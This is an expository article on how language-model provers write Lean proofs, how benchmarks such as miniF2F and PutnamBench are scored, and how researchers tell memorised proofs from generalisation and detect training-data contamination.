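# Generalisation and Retrieval in Theorem Proving by Language Models

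## How language models prove theorems, and what a checked proof leaves unsaid

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. For decades people did this by hand, which took a great deal of expert labour. A language model called GPT-f began to contribute in 2020. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that the maintainers of Metamath, an older proof system, added 23 of GPT-f's shorter proofs of known theorems to their main library. By 2026 a team of AI agents could formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

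The checking program determines whether a proof is correct, but not how the model produced it. The model may have worked the proof out, remembered it, copied it from material in its input, or found it after several thousand failed attempts, and the checker's verdict is the same in each case.

### A short theorem in Lean

Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning it comes with a program for checking proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, its large library of definitions and proved theorems. Here is a complete Lean file proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

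```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  use r + s
  omega
```

The first line loads Mathlib, which defines `Even`. The statement that follows has a name, two natural numbers `a` and `b`, the hypotheses `ha` and `hb` that both are even, and, after the colon, the claim `Even (a + b)`. The proof starts after the word `by`. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r, so the first `obtain` line extracts such an r from the hypothesis about `a`, together with the equation a = r + r. The next line does the same for `b`, with s. Then `use r + s` gives r + s as half of the sum, which leaves the equation a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) to prove. The last line, `omega`, proves it with an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic.

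Each of the four indented commands in the proof is a tactic. A tactic changes the proof state, which lists what remains to be proved and the assumptions available for proving it. Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to be correct. They build a fully explicit proof, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks.

One could also replace `by` and the four tactic lines with `ha.add hb`, which cites Mathlib's version of this theorem, `Even.add`. The kernel accepts both proofs. Anyone who knows that the lemma exists, or has just seen it, can write the short one without reasoning about even numbers.

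### Whole proofs and single steps

A prover is a language model, together with any program around it, that writes formal proofs. It can write a whole proof in one go. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Goedel-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover models as working this way. They take a statement and return a complete proof, without using tools or revising it. If Lean rejects the proof, the obvious remedy is to have the model try again. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached its best reported score on one standard test, 88.9%, with 8,192 tries at each theorem. This score, written pass@8192, is the share of theorems for which at least one try succeeds.

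The other way is to propose one tactic at a time. The model reads the current proof state and suggests several next steps, Lean runs them, and a search program chooses which of the resulting states to explore further. For the theorem above, the first suggestions might include the `obtain` line, a proof by induction and a direct appeal to `Even.add`. Much of this search produces no result. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) describes a stepwise search over a large problem collection that used some 21,364 days of processor time. About 1.5% of that time went to the 17.0% of problems that the search proved or disproved, and the rest went to problems it did not settle.

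The strongest provers of 2026 are agents, and they no longer fit neatly under either description. The model drafts a proof, sends it to Lean, reads the error messages, looks for useful lemmas in Mathlib and revises, often over many rounds. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built around an off-the-shelf model. Its agents can also hand difficult lemmas to child agents, which can delegate in turn, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 child agents. The number of "attempts" is therefore not very informative for such systems. Chung and colleagues, for example, count a plan of lemmas as a single attempt, even though their system may rework it up to sixteen times.

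### What the model has in front of it

The prompt nearly always contains the formal statement, usually ending in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The rest of the prompt varies a good deal. In a test of provers reported in *Numina Fuse* (2026), the agent worked in a directory with two files. One held the target, and the other held every definition and lemma that came before it in the original project, with all the lemmas proved. The agent could search both files and the wider library. The prover inside Goedel-Architect starts with only one lemma and the statements of the earlier results that the plan allows it to use, though it too can query Mathlib.

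Retrieved material need not be formal. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds: Lean declarations, passages of ordinary mathematical text, and fragments of proofs that a system has already completed, which can serve as worked examples. Some provers also receive the problem in English, or an entire informal proof. After a failed attempt, the prompt also includes the compiler's error messages. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes training a model this way: it submits a proof, receives the feedback and tries again until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

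For the theorem about even numbers, a prompt might contain the statement, the definition of `Even`, a proof of a similar fact about odd numbers, an error from the last attempt and a few retrieved lemmas. If `Even.add` is one of those lemmas, the model has almost nothing left to prove. This also happens outside toy examples. *SorryDB* (2026), a collection of unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, includes teaching repositories whose exercises are sometimes already proved in Mathlib.

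### The main tests in late 2026

miniF2F consists of 488 school-competition and course-level problems, half of them reserved for testing. A prover from September 2021 solved 29.2% of the test half. Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 in July 2025, and in June 2026 Chung and colleagues reported all 244, although for the last two their system needed several extra tries and an informal proof written by another model. A month later Mistral AI reported 100% on both halves with Leanstral 1.5, which anyone may download.

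PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, was meant to last longer. When it appeared in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, announced that the methods tried had solved one of its 640 Lean problems. The set has since grown to 672 problems, and Logical Intelligence reports on its *Aleph prover* page that Aleph had solved all of them by 25 August 2026, for just under $50,000 in total. EasyProver solved 669. Aleph also found 28 problems, about 4% of the benchmark, whose Lean statements did not match the English originals, and the maintainers accepted the corrections.

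Lean Workbook is more a source of training material than a test. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, 2024) announced two sets of 57,000 and 83,000 statements, machine-translated from natural-language problems, with proofs for about 5,000 statements in the smaller set. The translation introduced errors, and *SCOPE* (2026) finds that 7,448 of the collection's 139,826 problems do not parse. The supply of proofs has since grown, as *ProofEvolve* (2026) rechecked machine-written proofs released with Goedel-Prover and kept 20,554, roughly one for every seven statements. All of this is public, so it can be used to train new provers.

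Leanstral 1.5 solves only 34% of FATE-X, a harder test made up of doctoral-level algebra problems. ProofBench, another harder test, keeps its 100 graduate-level leaderboard problems private, according to Epoch AI. By contrast, the organisers of Lean's AI formalization leaderboard prefer problems with a publicly available informal solution. This helps ensure that the problems are solvable, but makes it harder to tell whether a model had already been exposed to the solution.

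### Reading the words "checked in Lean"

When the kernel accepts a proof, it has verified that the exact formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions in the imported files. Careful evaluations also guard against cheating. Comparator, a tool documented in Lean's package registry, compares the finished file with a fixed copy of the statement and permits only listed axioms, in practice the three standard ones. A prover therefore cannot pass by weakening the theorem or assuming it.

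The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a guide to the phrase in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The occasion was OpenAI's release, the month before, of 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them accompanied by Lean code. Buzzard's opening question is whether the Lean statement says what the English one says, and a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the danger. It asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It looks right and Lean compiles it without protest. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In about 38 of the OpenAI cases the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code proves a corollary. (OpenAI had not said otherwise; it had only supplied some code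 to go with each paper.)

Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so that a user can check the same proof with several different programs. Mismatches between what is claimed and what is proved may well be more common than kernel bugs. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, applies all four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. It reports that six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved.

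All four questions are about the code. A proof that a model copied line by line from its training data could satisfy them all, and should, since a copied proof is still a proof. Jiang and colleagues therefore list how a proof was obtained as a separate issue, which kernel acceptance does not settle.

### Weights, prompt and search

The possible sources of a proof are the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), the prompt, and the search the prover performs as it runs.

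Models learn proofs from their training data, sometimes despite precautions. PutnamBench was published without proofs to limit this. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports checking a 33.7-billion-token training corpus against the benchmarks later used for evaluation. The matching examples came to at most 11.55 million tokens, about 0.03% of the corpus, and the developers removed them. miniF2F has only 244 test problems, so even this small share could be enough to reveal their solutions. The automatic check also counted only exact matches after normalising symbols and names, so it would have missed a reworded problem. An informal solution in the training data can also help a model that is good at translating mathematics into Lean. Ganguly and colleagues say they cannot rule out such solutions in the training data of the model they used, whose cutoff date is not public.

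The prompt can contain a lemma, as in the `Even.add` case, or the whole idea of a proof. Goedel-Architect solves 75.6% of PutnamBench from the formal statements alone and 88.8% when it also receives informal proofs for the harder problems. The second figure is based on four tries rather than one, so the gain cannot be attributed to the informal proofs alone.

The effect of search is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. Mistral AI gave Leanstral 1.5 eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied only how many tokens the model could produce per attempt. It solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens, 493 with a million, and 587 with four million. Whatever the model remembered from training, it could not solve most of those 587 problems with only 50,000 tokens per attempt.

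But a proof can have more than one source. A search only tries steps that the model proposes, and those proposals come from the weights. An agent that looks up a lemma partway through a proof adds it from the library to its own prompt. To understand a particular success, it is therefore usually useful to ask what would have happened without one of these sources.

### Why the origin matters

People quote benchmark scores because they want to know how well a prover will do on other theorems. A score that comes from remembered answers doesn't help predict this. A score that depended on helpful lemmas in the prompt should carry over to projects where someone can supply equally helpful lemmas, and a score that used four million tokens per attempt may carry over to users who can pay for that many.

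Some evidence suggests that the scores do not carry over evenly. In *SorryDB*, the specialised provers Goedel Prover V2 and Kimina do relatively better on repositories of benchmark problems than on other Lean projects. Possible reasons include prior exposure to those problems, training concentrated on competition mathematics, and incompatibility, since both models learned from older versions of Lean. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model in the system. It started each of those three from an informal proof by another model. Six problems are too few to conclude much, and olympiad problems are hard.

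The contrast is sharpest for EasyProver, which proves 99.6% of PutnamBench and all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements about the behaviour of small computer programs. Ganguly and colleagues generated these statements for their study, so the model cannot have memorised their proofs. The statements also involve a different kind of mathematics, with many overflow checks and loop invariants, and the prover had thirty minutes for each. The two percentages therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from novelty and how much from difficulty.

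## What counts as retrieval and what counts as generalisation

A prover that reproduces a proof from its training data has retrieved it, and one that settles a question nobody had answered has done more than retrieve. Most successes fall between these cases, and researchers classify them using two kinds of definition. One is based on comparing the proof with texts the model may have seen, and the other on whether the model would have succeeded without those texts.

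### From verbatim recall to new ideas

The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can illustrate most of the range.

| What the prover does | An example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | It writes the four-tactic proof of `sum_even` exactly as a training file has it. |
| Recall with renamed variables | It writes the same four tactics, with `x` and `y` for `a` and `b`. |
| A known proof adapted to a variant | To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, it keeps the structure and changes `use r + s` to `use r + s + 1`. |
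| Known lemmas looked up and combined | To prove that a·c + b is even when a and b are, it finds `Even.mul_right` and `Even.add` in Mathlib and writes `(ha.mul_right c).add hb`. |
| A new intermediate idea | It states and proves an auxiliary claim that neither the goal nor the library suggests, and the rest becomes routine. |

The boundaries between retrieval and generalisation are not sharp. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) prints two neighbouring Mathlib lemmas about quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. `conj_conj_mul` and `conj_mul_conj` state different identities, but both have the same one-line proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`, which rewrites the goal using two earlier lemmas. A model that had learned one proof could prove the other lemma by copying it verbatim, and the only adaptation would be trying it on a different theorem.

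Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems answered in ordinary mathematical prose, and expert referees graded the answers. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, each by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for an analogous question. Several of the answers borrowed the earlier paper's phrasing, even line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. On a problem about stochastic partial differential equations, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. The idea may well be new, though the proof could still resemble other published work.

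How strictly to define "new" is partly a matter of choice. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) grades the devices in a collection of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released. It calls a device new if a search finds no precedent for it, even when all its parts are classical, and it grades new combinations of known ingredients and refinements of known techniques separately. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a similar spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao. It runs from reproducing a solution already in the literature to recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

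A tool can be useful in practice even if it ranks low on the scale. *Baldur* (2023), which describes an early system for writing whole proofs, notes that real projects often contain similar or even identical proofs close together, and that adapting them can be quite fruitful. The distinction between retrieval and generalisation matters when someone uses a score to predict performance on unfamiliar theorems.

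### Defining recall by similarity

Under a similarity definition, a success counts as recall if the proof is close enough to a stored text. Closeness is usually measured with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) examines a definition under which a text belongs to the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with that data. If n is small, nearly every Lean proof would count as already seen because it contains stock phrases, whereas a large n would make a proof count as new when its variables have been renamed.

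Lean allows comparisons that ignore the wording. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, compares two proofs by their premises, meaning the earlier results that each one cites. If A and B are the two sets of premises, their Jaccard distance is

```
1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

which is the fraction of all the cited premises that the proofs do not share. The two quaternion lemmas cite the same two premises, so their distance is 0. A proof that cites `Even.add` and one that cites both `Even.add` and `Even.mul_right` share one premise out of two, so their distance is 1/2. Porto first discards the technical lemmas that nearly every proof uses. (One of them, the fact that everything equals itself, has 69,580 citations in Mathlib.) Renaming variables cannot change this distance. On the other hand, it carries no information about how a proof puts its premises together.

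Such measures can show that an output resembles stored text, but not that the model used that text. Liu and colleagues trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. With stricter filters that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the passages that the new models completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model and found that many of the passages completed in this way were software licences and other boilerplate.

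Similarity between theorems can also make a test misleading. Yang and colleagues divided Mathlib's theorems into training and test sets in two ways: at random, and so that every test proof needed at least one premise that no training proof had used. Their prover, ReProver, proved 51.2% of the test theorems under the random split and 26.3% under the stricter one. They argue that random splits inflate scores because a model can memorise the proofs of similar theorems. Memorisation probably explains part of the difference, but the score of `tidy`, a fixed heuristic tactic that involves no training, also fell, from 23.8% to 5.3%. The theorems in the stricter test set must therefore be harder for some other reason as well.

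### Defining recall by its effect

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that does not compare texts at all. Feldman's setting is classification, in which a program learns to attach labels to examples, such as the names of birds to photographs. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure, and h the classifier it produces. Example i consists of an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ. How far the procedure has memorised this label is

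```
mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ]  for h trained on S
             − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ]  for h trained on S without example i
```

The difference is close to 1 if the classifier labels the heron correctly only when that photograph was in its training set, and close to 0 if other photographs of herons would have been enough.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to text. They average over many random training sets S, drawn from a larger collection:

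```
mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)]  over sets S that contain x
       − E[M(A(S), x)]  over sets S that do not contain x
```

Here x is a document, A(S) is the model trained on S, E denotes an average, and M measures how well the model does on x. Zhang and colleagues estimated the two averages by training 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the collection. For any given document, about 100 of the models were trained on it and 300 were not, so the same 400 models could be used for every document.

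For a prover, M can be the chance that Lean accepts the model's proof of a theorem. Suppose models trained with a certain proof succeed on its theorem 90% of the time. If models trained without it succeed 85% of the time, the proof's counterfactual memorisation is 0.05, and having it in the training data hardly mattered. If they succeed 10% of the time, the value is 0.80. M could instead be the chance of reproducing the training proof word for word, but that wouldn't measure how much the model needs that proof to prove the theorem, because a model trained without it might find another proof just as easily.

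Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, the difference in performance on one example between models trained with and without another. It could measure how much training on `conj_conj_mul` helps with `conj_mul_conj`, or how much an old textbook solution helps with a newly formalised exercise.

When the training data contains several copies of a text, removing one leaves the others, so the measured effect is small even if the model has memorised the text. Zhang and colleagues found that, among documents with near-duplicates, counterfactual memorisation decreased as the number of duplicates increased, with a correlation of −0.39. This suited their purpose because they wanted to ignore common knowledge, but it is a problem for proofs because Mathlib is public and many sites mirror it. To measure recall from training, one would have to remove the proof and all its copies and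 close variants. Someone must decide what counts as a close variant, so a causal definition still needs a judgement of similarity.

The other difficulty is that retraining takes a lot of computation. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) removed 50 passages from the training data one at a time, which meant retraining a model of only 124 million parameters 50 times for each random seed. Doing this for a leading prover would take an enormous amount of computation, so most methods of detecting recall rely on indirect evidence.

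### The same measure for a lemma in the prompt

Removing something from a prompt is much cheaper, because the weights stay as they are. The standard measure, as *AttriBoT* (2024) gives it, compares how probable the model's response is with and without one source:

```
log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)
```

R is the response, Q the question, C everything supplied as context, and s the source being tested. Testing many sources one at a time still takes a lot of computation. *ContextCite* (2024) instead removes random groups of sources and estimates each source's effect from as few as 32 trials.

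For theorem proving, success is a more useful quantity than the probability of one particular response. A recorded proof that cites a lemma by name will become far less probable once that lemma disappears, even if the model has an equally good proof without it. For a lemma ℓ and a target theorem t, the analogous quantity is

```
effect(ℓ, t) = Pr[Lean accepts a proof of t]  when the prompt contains ℓ
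             − Pr[Lean accepts a proof of t]  when the prompt omits ℓ
```

Both conditions must use the same weights, budget and prompt, apart from ℓ. An irrelevant lemma can replace ℓ in the prompt that omits it, to keep the prompts equally long. If the prover can search Mathlib, the experimenter must also hide ℓ there, or the prover may look it up.

### Five hard cases

If a theorem's whole proof is `by omega`, a similarity definition classes the proof as recalled, because many training files contain exactly that text. But any competent prover would write it after a glance at the goal, and deleting this particular proof from the training data would change almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, not because it remembers the sentence. They checked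 how probable each completion was after unrelated openings, and found that between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier tests would have labelled memorised were consistent with the completion simply being common.

A theorem may also be a special case of a Mathlib lemma. Mathlib proves that n + 0 = n for every n, and a test might ask for 3 + 0 = 3. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, ran into this example while checking whether two Lean statements were equivalent. Their method tried to prove each statement from the other. The special case follows from the general law, but Lean's automation can prove the general law unaided. Both attempts therefore succeeded, and the method accepted the statements as equivalent. The method now checks whether automation can prove either statement without the other. The same check is useful here, because a lemma doesn't help if the prover can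 succeed just as easily without it.

Other special cases are hard to prove without the general theorem. For example, the fact that infinitely many primes end in the digit 3 follows directly from Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is in Mathlib. Without that theorem, a prover would have to develop a good deal of number theory. A comparison of texts might put this example in the same category as 3 + 0 = 3, since both are particular instances of a general statement. But removing the general statement would make the result about primes far harder to prove, while barely affecting 3 + 0 = 3. Leaving Dirichlet's theorem in the searchable library would therefore be leakage if the test is meant to measure more than whether the prover can find it.

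A proof may also exist in prose but not in Lean. Jana and colleagues built a test mostly from theorems in Mizar, an older proof system with its own language. No Lean versions of these theorems exist online, so they argue that a Lean formalisation "cannot have been memorized". This is a good argument about the Lean text, but it does not cover the mathematics, because the Mizar library is published in a journal. This matters less for their own test, because each task supplies an English proof and asks the system to translate it. Translation is still difficult. Given the English proof and four attempts at each task, the coding agent Claude Code produced a Lean theorem that compiled and passed the judges' check of its meaning in 41.9% of tasks.

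When the training data contains a journal article's proof of a theorem but no Lean version, a search for similar Lean code would find nothing. A causal test could not remove a Lean proof, but removing the article might greatly lower the model's chance of success. If so, it is more accurate to say that the model recalled the argument and worked out the formalisation than to label the whole proof retrieval or generalisation.

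Suppose a model has memorised every lemma in Mathlib and proves a new theorem by combining two of them for the first time. It would do worse if it had never seen either lemma, but it had no proof of the theorem, or of a close variant, to recall. This counts as generalisation from memorised lemmas. Feldman gives a reason to expect such mixtures of memorisation and generalisation. A learner that has met a rare kind of case only once cannot tell whether it is an outlier or the first of many, so the best policy is to memorise it. In a worked example with 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, a learner that fails to fit the cases it met only once falls about 7% short of the best achievable accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare items can also help a model combine them. Neither work concerns theorem proving,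 but a lemma that occurs in only one training proof poses the same problem.

The last case is a program that contains only a table of proofs for all 244 theorems in the miniF2F test set, so it scores 100%. This is recall under both definitions, since the output matches a stored text and deleting an entry reduces success on that theorem from 1 to 0. If the program encrypts the stored proofs and renames the variables in its output, a search for matching text fails, but deleting an entry still has the same effect. No score on those 244 theorems could distinguish the program from a capable prover, but testing both on a theorem outside the table would.

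### Two general arguments

People sometimes infer the origin of a proof from a general argument, without any experiment. One such argument concludes that the model reasoned:

1. Lean accepts the proof.
2. The proof appears nowhere in the model's training data.
3. A model cannot have recalled a proof that appears nowhere in its training data.
4. If a model did not recall a correct proof, it must have reasoned its way to it.

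Lean can check whether the proof is correct, but outsiders often cannot check whether it appears in the training data, and a search for exact matches can easily miss a reworded copy. Even if the proof is absent, the model may have retrieved the argument in another language, or a proof of a neighbouring theorem, as the three systems did with the geometry problem. A model that retrieved nothing relevant has not necessarily generalised either, because the prompt may have contained the decisive lemma, or a lucky combination of tactics may have worked after thousands of attempts.

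*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) makes a version of this argument. One of its models, Codex, turned informal proofs into formal outlines. Its training data predated the release of miniF2F, so it could not have memorised the exact problems and proofs, and the paper therefore considers it "inappropriate" to attribute its abilities to memorisation. The dates do rule out the benchmark's own files. They do not rule out informal solutions to the same competition problems. (For the model that wrote the informal proofs, the paper relies on a separate study by that model's developers, who found no evidence that memorisation explained its abilities.)

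A model that solves an open problem has not recalled a finished proof. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 unsolved questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which the literature contains no complete solution to memorise. They also warn that a solution may consist of known ideas in a new arrangement, and that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. Even when a model succeeds, experts can disagree about how much of its proof is new.

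The opposite argument concludes that the model only retrieved:

1. Every step of the proof has a precedent in the training data or the library.
2. If a step has a precedent, the model took it from there.
3. If the model retrieved every step, it retrieved the proof.

If the steps are small enough, the claim about precedents is true of every formal proof, because Lean's kernel accepts only a fixed set of basic rules. By that standard, everything mathematicians have ever done is retrieval. The next premise is wrong because resemblance does not establish cause, as the proof `by omega` shows.

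The most serious error is to infer that a whole proof is retrieved because each of its steps is, which ignores the work of choosing and arranging the steps. In the 2023 version of Mathlib that Yang and colleagues studied, a theorem had an average of 33,160 premises available for its proof. There are about 36 trillion ordered sequences of three such premises and about 10⁴⁵ of ten, and nearly all of them are useless. A prover that finds a useful sequence has added something that no single premise contains.

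If one document contains all the steps of a proof in the same order, the prover had little to choose or arrange. This is roughly what happened with the geometry problem, where a single earlier paper supplied both the outline and the steps. It is fair to call that proof retrieved, even though it proves a different theorem from the one in the paper.

### Why shares of credit need not add up to 100%

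It is tempting to ask what percentage of a success came from memory and what percentage from the prompt. Often there is no such division. Suppose two provers each attempt a theorem with an idea recalled from training and a lemma supplied in the prompt, and suppose an experimenter can take away either. Their success rates might look like this:

| What is available | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
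| The recalled idea and the lemma | 80% | 80% |
| The recalled idea only | 0% | 80% |
| The lemma only | 0% | 80% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Prover A needs both the idea and the lemma, so removing either one lowers its success rate from 80% to zero. Each therefore gets 80 percentage points of credit, which adds up to 160 points for a success rate of 80%. Prover B needs only one of the two, so removing either one alone makes no difference and each gets zero credit, even though B fails completely when both are removed.

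In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied cases like prover B, using cybersecurity questions instead of theorems. They trained models on one set of documents, so they knew what information the weights had received, and then gave the models prompts containing passages from those documents and from others. A helpful passage could receive an attribution score near zero because the model had already learned its content in training. They also adapted four attribution methods to judge whether each passage contributed through the prompt or through the weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

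Trinh and colleagues therefore measure separately whether passages are sufficient and whether they are necessary. In one test, the three passages that a method ranked highest gave the model the full benefit of the context on their own. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of the benefit, because the remaining passages could supply much of the same information.

Search also makes it harder to measure how much a prover relies on memory, because the effect of a recalled idea can change with the number of attempts even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the idea raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 0.1% to 1%, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt, the idea adds less than one percentage point. With 100 attempts, it raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63%. With 8,192 attempts, the prover is almost certain to succeed either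 way, so the idea again makes almost no difference.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging what each source adds over every order in which the sources could be introduced. For both provers, it assigns 40 points to the recalled idea and 40 to the lemma, which add up to the correct total of 80. Yet removing the lemma would stop prover A completely and would not affect prover B. An experiment that tests all four combinations, with each source either present or absent, can tell the two provers apart.

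## Finding proofs recalled from the training data

Retraining is so expensive that researchers usually look for recall by other methods, which depend on what they can access. A prover's developers can search its training data, but outsiders often have only the prover's answers and perhaps its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

### Matching runs of text

The most common method is to search for n-grams that a test problem shares with the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of general-purpose language models, describes a typical procedure. The developers indexed the 8-grams in 208 benchmarks and checked each training document's 8-grams against the index. They then removed the documents that matched any of the 18 benchmarks for which they report scores. Matches were rare, and the highest rate was 0.026% of documents.

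Such a search easily misses copies in Lean. Suppose a training file contains the statement of `sum_even`, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, but with `x` and `y` in place of `a` and `b`. If every bracket and symbol counts as a token, the two statements share no run of eight tokens, because every such run includes a variable. An English proof from a textbook shares even less with the Lean version. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search cannot find paraphrased or translated problems.

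Searches for matching text also produce false positives. *SRPO* (2026) reports a search of a training set for 8-grams shared with seven benchmarks. The search flagged three of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, but all three matches were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Lean files also contain a lot of stock text. Many training examples for provers start with the same header, including the line `open BigOperators Real Nat Topology Rat`, so a search that includes the headers will match nearly everything.

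Even a genuine match may involve only the question. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematical problems about wireless communication, describes a search for 13-grams from the problems with the answers left out. A match in this search shows that the wording of a problem overlaps, but the model may never have seen the answer. Two of the collections searched were repackaged copies of the same data and produced identical matches for every problem, so searching the second added no evidence.

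### Looking for near matches

A search can catch renamed variables by ignoring names. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes five checks of its training data against miniF2F and PutnamBench, and any training example that matches on at least one check is removed. Two checks compare text, either whole or in n-grams. Another compares the structure of Lean statements after standardising the variable names, so it would find the copy of `sum_even` with `x` and `y`. It could still miss a copy that also lists the two hypotheses in the opposite order, because Lean treats that as a different statement.

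The developers use embeddings to find looser resemblances. A language model turns each statement into a long list of numbers, and statements with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The developers also use embeddings to remove near-duplicates from the easier part of their own training data, treating two statements as duplicates if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, exceeds 0.75. No threshold suits every case. The statements that a + b is even and that a·b is even may have very similar embeddings although their proofs differ, while two versions of one olympiad problem may have quite different embeddings. The search for duplicates also compares statements only within blocks of 5,000, with 100 statements shared between neighbouring blocks, so it misses copies in distant blocks.

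The remaining check strips variable names and constants from proofs and compares the patterns of tactics that are left. The proof of `sum_even` becomes roughly `obtain`, `obtain`, `use`, `omega`. The proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even has nearly the same pattern, so this check can find a close variant that a comparison of statements would miss. However, many unrelated theorems have proofs that consist of `omega` alone, so a match between two of those is not evidence of recall.

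False positives are a bigger problem when trying to show that a prover recalled a particular proof than when cleaning a training set, where they only remove some harmless examples. To show recall, it makes sense to start from the model's proof, find the nearest one in the training data by wording, tactics or cited premises, and ask whether a prover trained without that example would probably have written the same proof.

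### How many test problems the searches have found

Few developers of Lean provers publish counts. *Pythagoras-Prover* does not report how many examples its five checks removed. *daVinci-Prover* does give counts, for the training corpus that its developers assembled:

| Test | Problems | Found in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 244 | 16 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 360 | 9 |
| ProofNet | 186 | 2 |
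| ProverBench | 325 | 1 |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 1 |
| FATE (three sets) | 350 | 0 |
| Total | 2,137 | 29 |

These figures are probably too low. The automatic check missed reworded problems, and it counted a Lean statement only if it had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. `sum_even` has only about 70 characters, so a copy under another name would not have counted unless records of its source identified it. The length rule prevents false matches between short, generic statements, but it can also miss real copies that are short. The table also leaves out statements that were merely similar, which the developers set aside for manual review.

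Sixteen problems are 6.6% of the miniF2F test, a large share compared with the improvements that developers hope to measure. The extra training stage proposed in *daVinci-Prover* raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score from 92.6% to 93.9%, a gain of about three problems. Sixteen leaked answers could have affected the score much more than that, so it was important to remove them before training. However, the search did not cover the training data of the Qwen models that the developers started from, and those models may have seen the same problems.

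Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024), in *miniCTX*, instead looked at what was publicly available and found full formal solutions on GitHub to at least 84 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, including 12 of the 19 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmark's own repository held 72 of the solutions, written in the older language Lean 3. Nearly all modern language models train on public code from GitHub, though this doesn't prove that a given model trained on these solutions. Outsiders should therefore assume that a model may have seen solutions to about a third of the test problems unless its developers can show otherwise.

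### Retraining without the matches

Once a search has found the overlapping documents, developers can train a second model without them and compare scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of methods for choosing training documents, describes doing this for general text. The researchers removed every document that shared a 13-gram with their benchmarks (0.13% of 630 million), selected the training data again, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch on 70 billion tokens. Their selection method still did better than random selection, and they conclude that contamination did not explain its advantage.

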